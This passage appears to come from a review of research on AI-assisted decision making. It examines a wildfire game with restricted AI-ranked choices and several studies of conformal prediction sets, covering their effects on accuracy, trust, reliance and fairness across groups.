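The board is a forest of 10 × 10 tiles, some of them on fire. On each turn the player douses one burning tile, which becomes burnt ground and can't spread the fire. The other burning tiles may set fire to their healthy neighbours, with a chance between 10% and 90% that depends on how many trees the neighbour has. A burning tile that the player doesn't douse burns out after three turns. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

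The researchers trained an AI agent on 150,000 simulated games. It rates each burning tile by its estimate of how well the game will go if the player douses that tile. The system rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and lets the player choose only tiles rated within ε of the best. If four tiles have ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.6 and 0, the player can choose between two of them at ε = 0.1, three at ε = 0.5 and all four at ε = 1. The excluded tiles appear faded and the player can't select them, so this is a strict system. It does not use a conformal predictor, and coverage has no meaning because no tile is the "true answer".

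The system also adds a small random bonus to every rating except the top one, which sometimes lets in a tile that would just have missed the cut. Thanks to this randomness, the average reward V changes gradually with ε instead of jumping. Straitouri and colleagues proved that

|V(ε) − V(ε′)| ≤ L × |ε − ε′|

for some constant L, so similar values of ε give similar results. Their search algorithm uses this fact. It divides the values of ε into ranges, tries the midpoint of each, drops the ranges that do clearly worse than the best, and cuts the rest in half. On the recorded games, it came closer to the best ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly. But the run that the researchers illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as the participants played, so it must have reused results. They also set L to 150, far below what the formula in their proof gives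 for this game, so the proof doesn't guarantee success at that setting.

### How large the gains were

The study covered about 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each. Players did best with ε between 0.08 and 0.12. Their average reward was 29.65% higher than that of people who could douse any burning tile, and 2.31% higher than that of the AI agent playing alone. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.01).

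These percentages measure the reduction in forest lost rather than the increase in score. The reward is minus one for each tile that catches fire, so the total is roughly the score minus 100. If people playing alone lost 40 tiles per game, a 29.65% improvement would cut the loss to about 28 and raise the score from 60 to 72, a 20% increase. The agent alone would lose just under 29 tiles, so the team would save about two-thirds of a tile more per game than the agent. If people alone lost the whole forest, the same percentages would still give the team a lead of less than two tiles.

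The 2.31% may also be slightly too high. The researchers appear to have picked the best ε and measured its advantage on the same games, since they mention no separate test. The highest of many averages is usually partly due to luck, and an ordinary p-value doesn't correct for picking it. Each person also played ten games, so the results are not fully independent. These problems don't cast doubt on the 29.65%, but they matter for a lead as small as 2.31%. In support of the 2.31%, the best range combines five values of ε and about 2,000 games, and the researchers report that people beat the agent at several values. A new batch of games at an ε fixed in advance would settle the question.

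The experiment had no lenient version, in which players would see the tiles the agent ranked highest but could still click on any fire. Players might have done just as well that way, so the game adds no support to the earlier finding that people label images more accurately with a strict system than with a lenient one. It also provides no evidence about trust. The appendix reproduces the consent form, the tutorial and a short quiz on the rules, none of which includes a question about whether players trusted the system or minded the restriction. Straitouri and colleagues call the game a toy and would like to see tests on real tasks, though even this study cost £5,280.

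### Sets that people are free to ignore

Other teams have run experiments in which people saw a prediction set but could choose any answer. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, asked whether it helps that conformal sets vary in length with the classifier's confidence. They preregistered the experiment but later replaced one dataset and changed the statistical test, and they disclosed both changes.

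The main trial had 450 participants and three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in Reddit comments, and saying what kind of thing a name in a sentence refers to. For each task, one group had no help, another always saw the classifier's top three labels, and a third saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.68 to 2.49 labels.

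People were more accurate with conformal sets than with the top three on every task, and more accurate than people without help. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. In a follow-up with slightly longer conformal sets at the same target coverage, accuracy fell to 56.9%. This supports the group's view that shorter lists are easier to use, even when people are free to choose an answer outside the list.

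Complementarity was harder to achieve. People with conformal sets beat both the classifier and people without help only on the photographs. On the other two tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than people with the sets. Its accuracy on the Reddit comments was 67.2%, eight points above theirs. But Cresswell and colleagues had not tuned their sets for human accuracy, so the result doesn't show the best a lenient system could do.

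In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) set a much harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. They recruited 600 people and gave each 16 images, 12 of which the researchers had badly degraded with effects such as blur, snow or frost. Participants could search the full catalogue of labels whatever the classifier suggested. Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the classifier's top label, 64% with its top ten and 66% with conformal sets. Participants saw the classifier's scores with the top label and the top ten, but not with the conformal sets.

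The overall figures hide large differences, and they depend on the researchers' deliberate balance of easy and hard images. On degraded images that the classifier still found easy, people were right 89.6% of the time with the single label and only 79.5% with conformal sets. On the hard degraded images the order reversed, but the lists were enormous:

| Hard degraded images | No help | Top label | Top ten | Conformal set |
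|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Sets averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

People given lists of about 91 labels did no better than people with no help, even though nine in ten lists contained the right answer. People given the other displays did worse than those with no help. High coverage is not enough if a person has to read through 91 labels to benefit from it. The experiment didn't include a strict system, so we don't know whether one would have helped here.

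### Trust, reliance and accuracy

People who say they trust a system may not follow it, and following it may not make them more accurate. Of these experiments, only the one in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) asked participants to rate their trust. At the end of a survey, they answered the question "Overall, how much do you trust this model?" on a scale from 1 to 10.

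| Study | Free to leave the set? | Performance measure | Reliance measure | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straitouri and colleagues, wildfire | no | forest lost | none | none |
| Cresswell and colleagues, 2024 trial | yes | accuracy | share of answers taken from the set | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes | accuracy | share of people who never left the set | no rating, but willingness to pay |
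| Babbar and colleagues | yes | accuracy | wrong answers taken from the set | rating from 1 to 10 |

In the first of two studies by Babbar and colleagues, 30 people labelled 18 small photographs. Half the participants saw the classifier's top label and half saw a conformal set. Average trust was 8.00 with the sets and 5.87 with the single label, a large and statistically significant difference. Accuracy was 76% in both groups, so this comparison does not support the suggestion in the paper's abstract that sets improve the joint performance of the person and the classifier.

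The choice of images also favoured the sets. The researchers picked six photographs where the top label was wrong but the set contained the right answer, and their description of the other photographs implies that both were right. One group therefore saw top labels that were wrong a third of the time, while the other saw sets that always contained the right answer, so the second group had good reason to trust the computer more.

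The second study, with 60 people and 15 new images, compared ordinary conformal sets with a system that gives smaller sets and sometimes gives none, leaving the person to decide alone. People using this system were more accurate (76% against 67%) and reported more trust (8.00 against 6.87). On three of the images, the ordinary set lacked the right answer and the other system showed no set. People who saw the ordinary sets for these images chose one of the wrong labels in them 93% of the time, although they could have given any answer.

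That figure comes from three hand-picked images and 30 people, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice. But it does show that letting people choose an answer outside the list can help very little. If they hardly ever do so when the list is wrong, a lenient system loses nearly as many correct answers as a strict one.

Reliance on the sets looked more sensible in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, who told participants how often the sets contained the right answer. For the Reddit comments, the stated figure was 92%, and people chose 92% of their answers from the conformal set. The match was almost as close on the other tasks. But matching averages don't show that people went outside the set at the right times, since a person could reject 8% of the sets and be wrong to do so every time.

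In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 90% of people with conformal sets never chose an answer outside them on the clean images, compared with 48% on the degraded images. The researchers also asked what people would pay to keep the same display for another round. The average was $1.78 for conformal sets and $1.84 for the top ten, a difference well within the margin of error, although people had earned slightly more in bonuses with the conformal sets. Willingness to pay measures perceived value, which isn't quite the same as trust, but it also didn't track the actual benefit.

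### Unequal help for different groups

An average gain can also hide who benefits. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, ran another preregistered experiment with 600 participants, who were again free to choose any answer. Participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or the emotion in a recorded voice. The researchers compared how much prediction sets helped with photographs of younger and older people, and with biographies and voices of women and men.

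Many researchers regard a system as fair if it has the same coverage for every group. To equalize coverage, the designer has to lengthen the lists for groups that the classifier labels less accurately and can shorten them for the others. In the photograph task, this cut the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 percentage points to 2.6 but widened the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 labels to 3.16.

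Equal coverage widened the gap between groups in how much the sets helped, in all three tasks. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and 8% for those of older people. With equal coverage, the odds rose by 37% for the younger group and fell by 9% for the older one. Some of these estimates are not statistically significant. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of similar size instead.

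This advice may not apply to a strict system, where lower coverage for one group would lower the maximum possible accuracy for that group, however short its lists were. A designer would have to check accuracy for each group directly.

### Is coverage the right promise?

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a coverage guarantee may not match what a decision maker wants. The trouble with equal coverage is one case of this. The paper's main example is a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online. Because coverage is an average, the doctor can't tell from it whether a particular patient's list contains the right diagnosis. The list also doesn't show which of its diagnoses is most likely.

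Some errors are also worse than others. Even if psoriasis is more likely than melanoma, it can still be wise to treat the case as a possible melanoma, because missing a melanoma is much worse. A doctor with a reliable probability for each disease could weigh this up, but a bare list omits the probabilities. Hullman and colleagues accept that probabilities are hard to make accurate when there are many possible labels, and that they can mislead a doctor who has information that the model lacks.

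Gomez Rodriguez also studied AI confidence values with Nina Corvelo Benz in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (2025). The study did not use prediction sets, so it does not test restricted choice.

In its work on prediction sets, the group already partly answers Hullman and colleagues by tuning α for human accuracy rather than coverage. But a missed melanoma lowers accuracy no more than a missed case of psoriasis, so tuning for accuracy doesn't account for some errors being more harmful than others. The wildfire method is more promising here, since a designer could build the harm of each error into the reward.

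Clinicians may also want something other than a single label. Hullman and colleagues cite interviews by Lu and colleagues (2022), in which clinicians described using prediction sets to rule out conditions that would make a treatment dangerous, or to decide which patients should stay in hospital. For ruling out conditions, a large set that includes an unlikely but dangerous one could be more useful than a small set that maximizes accuracy.

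A strict system is also a problem when the person has information that the computer lacks. A doctor can't choose melanoma if it isn't on the list, even if the patient has just described a symptom that points to it. Straitouri and colleagues cite what doctors learn from talking with patients as a reason to pursue complementarity. Their game could not test the effect of such knowledge, because the players and the AI agent saw the same board.
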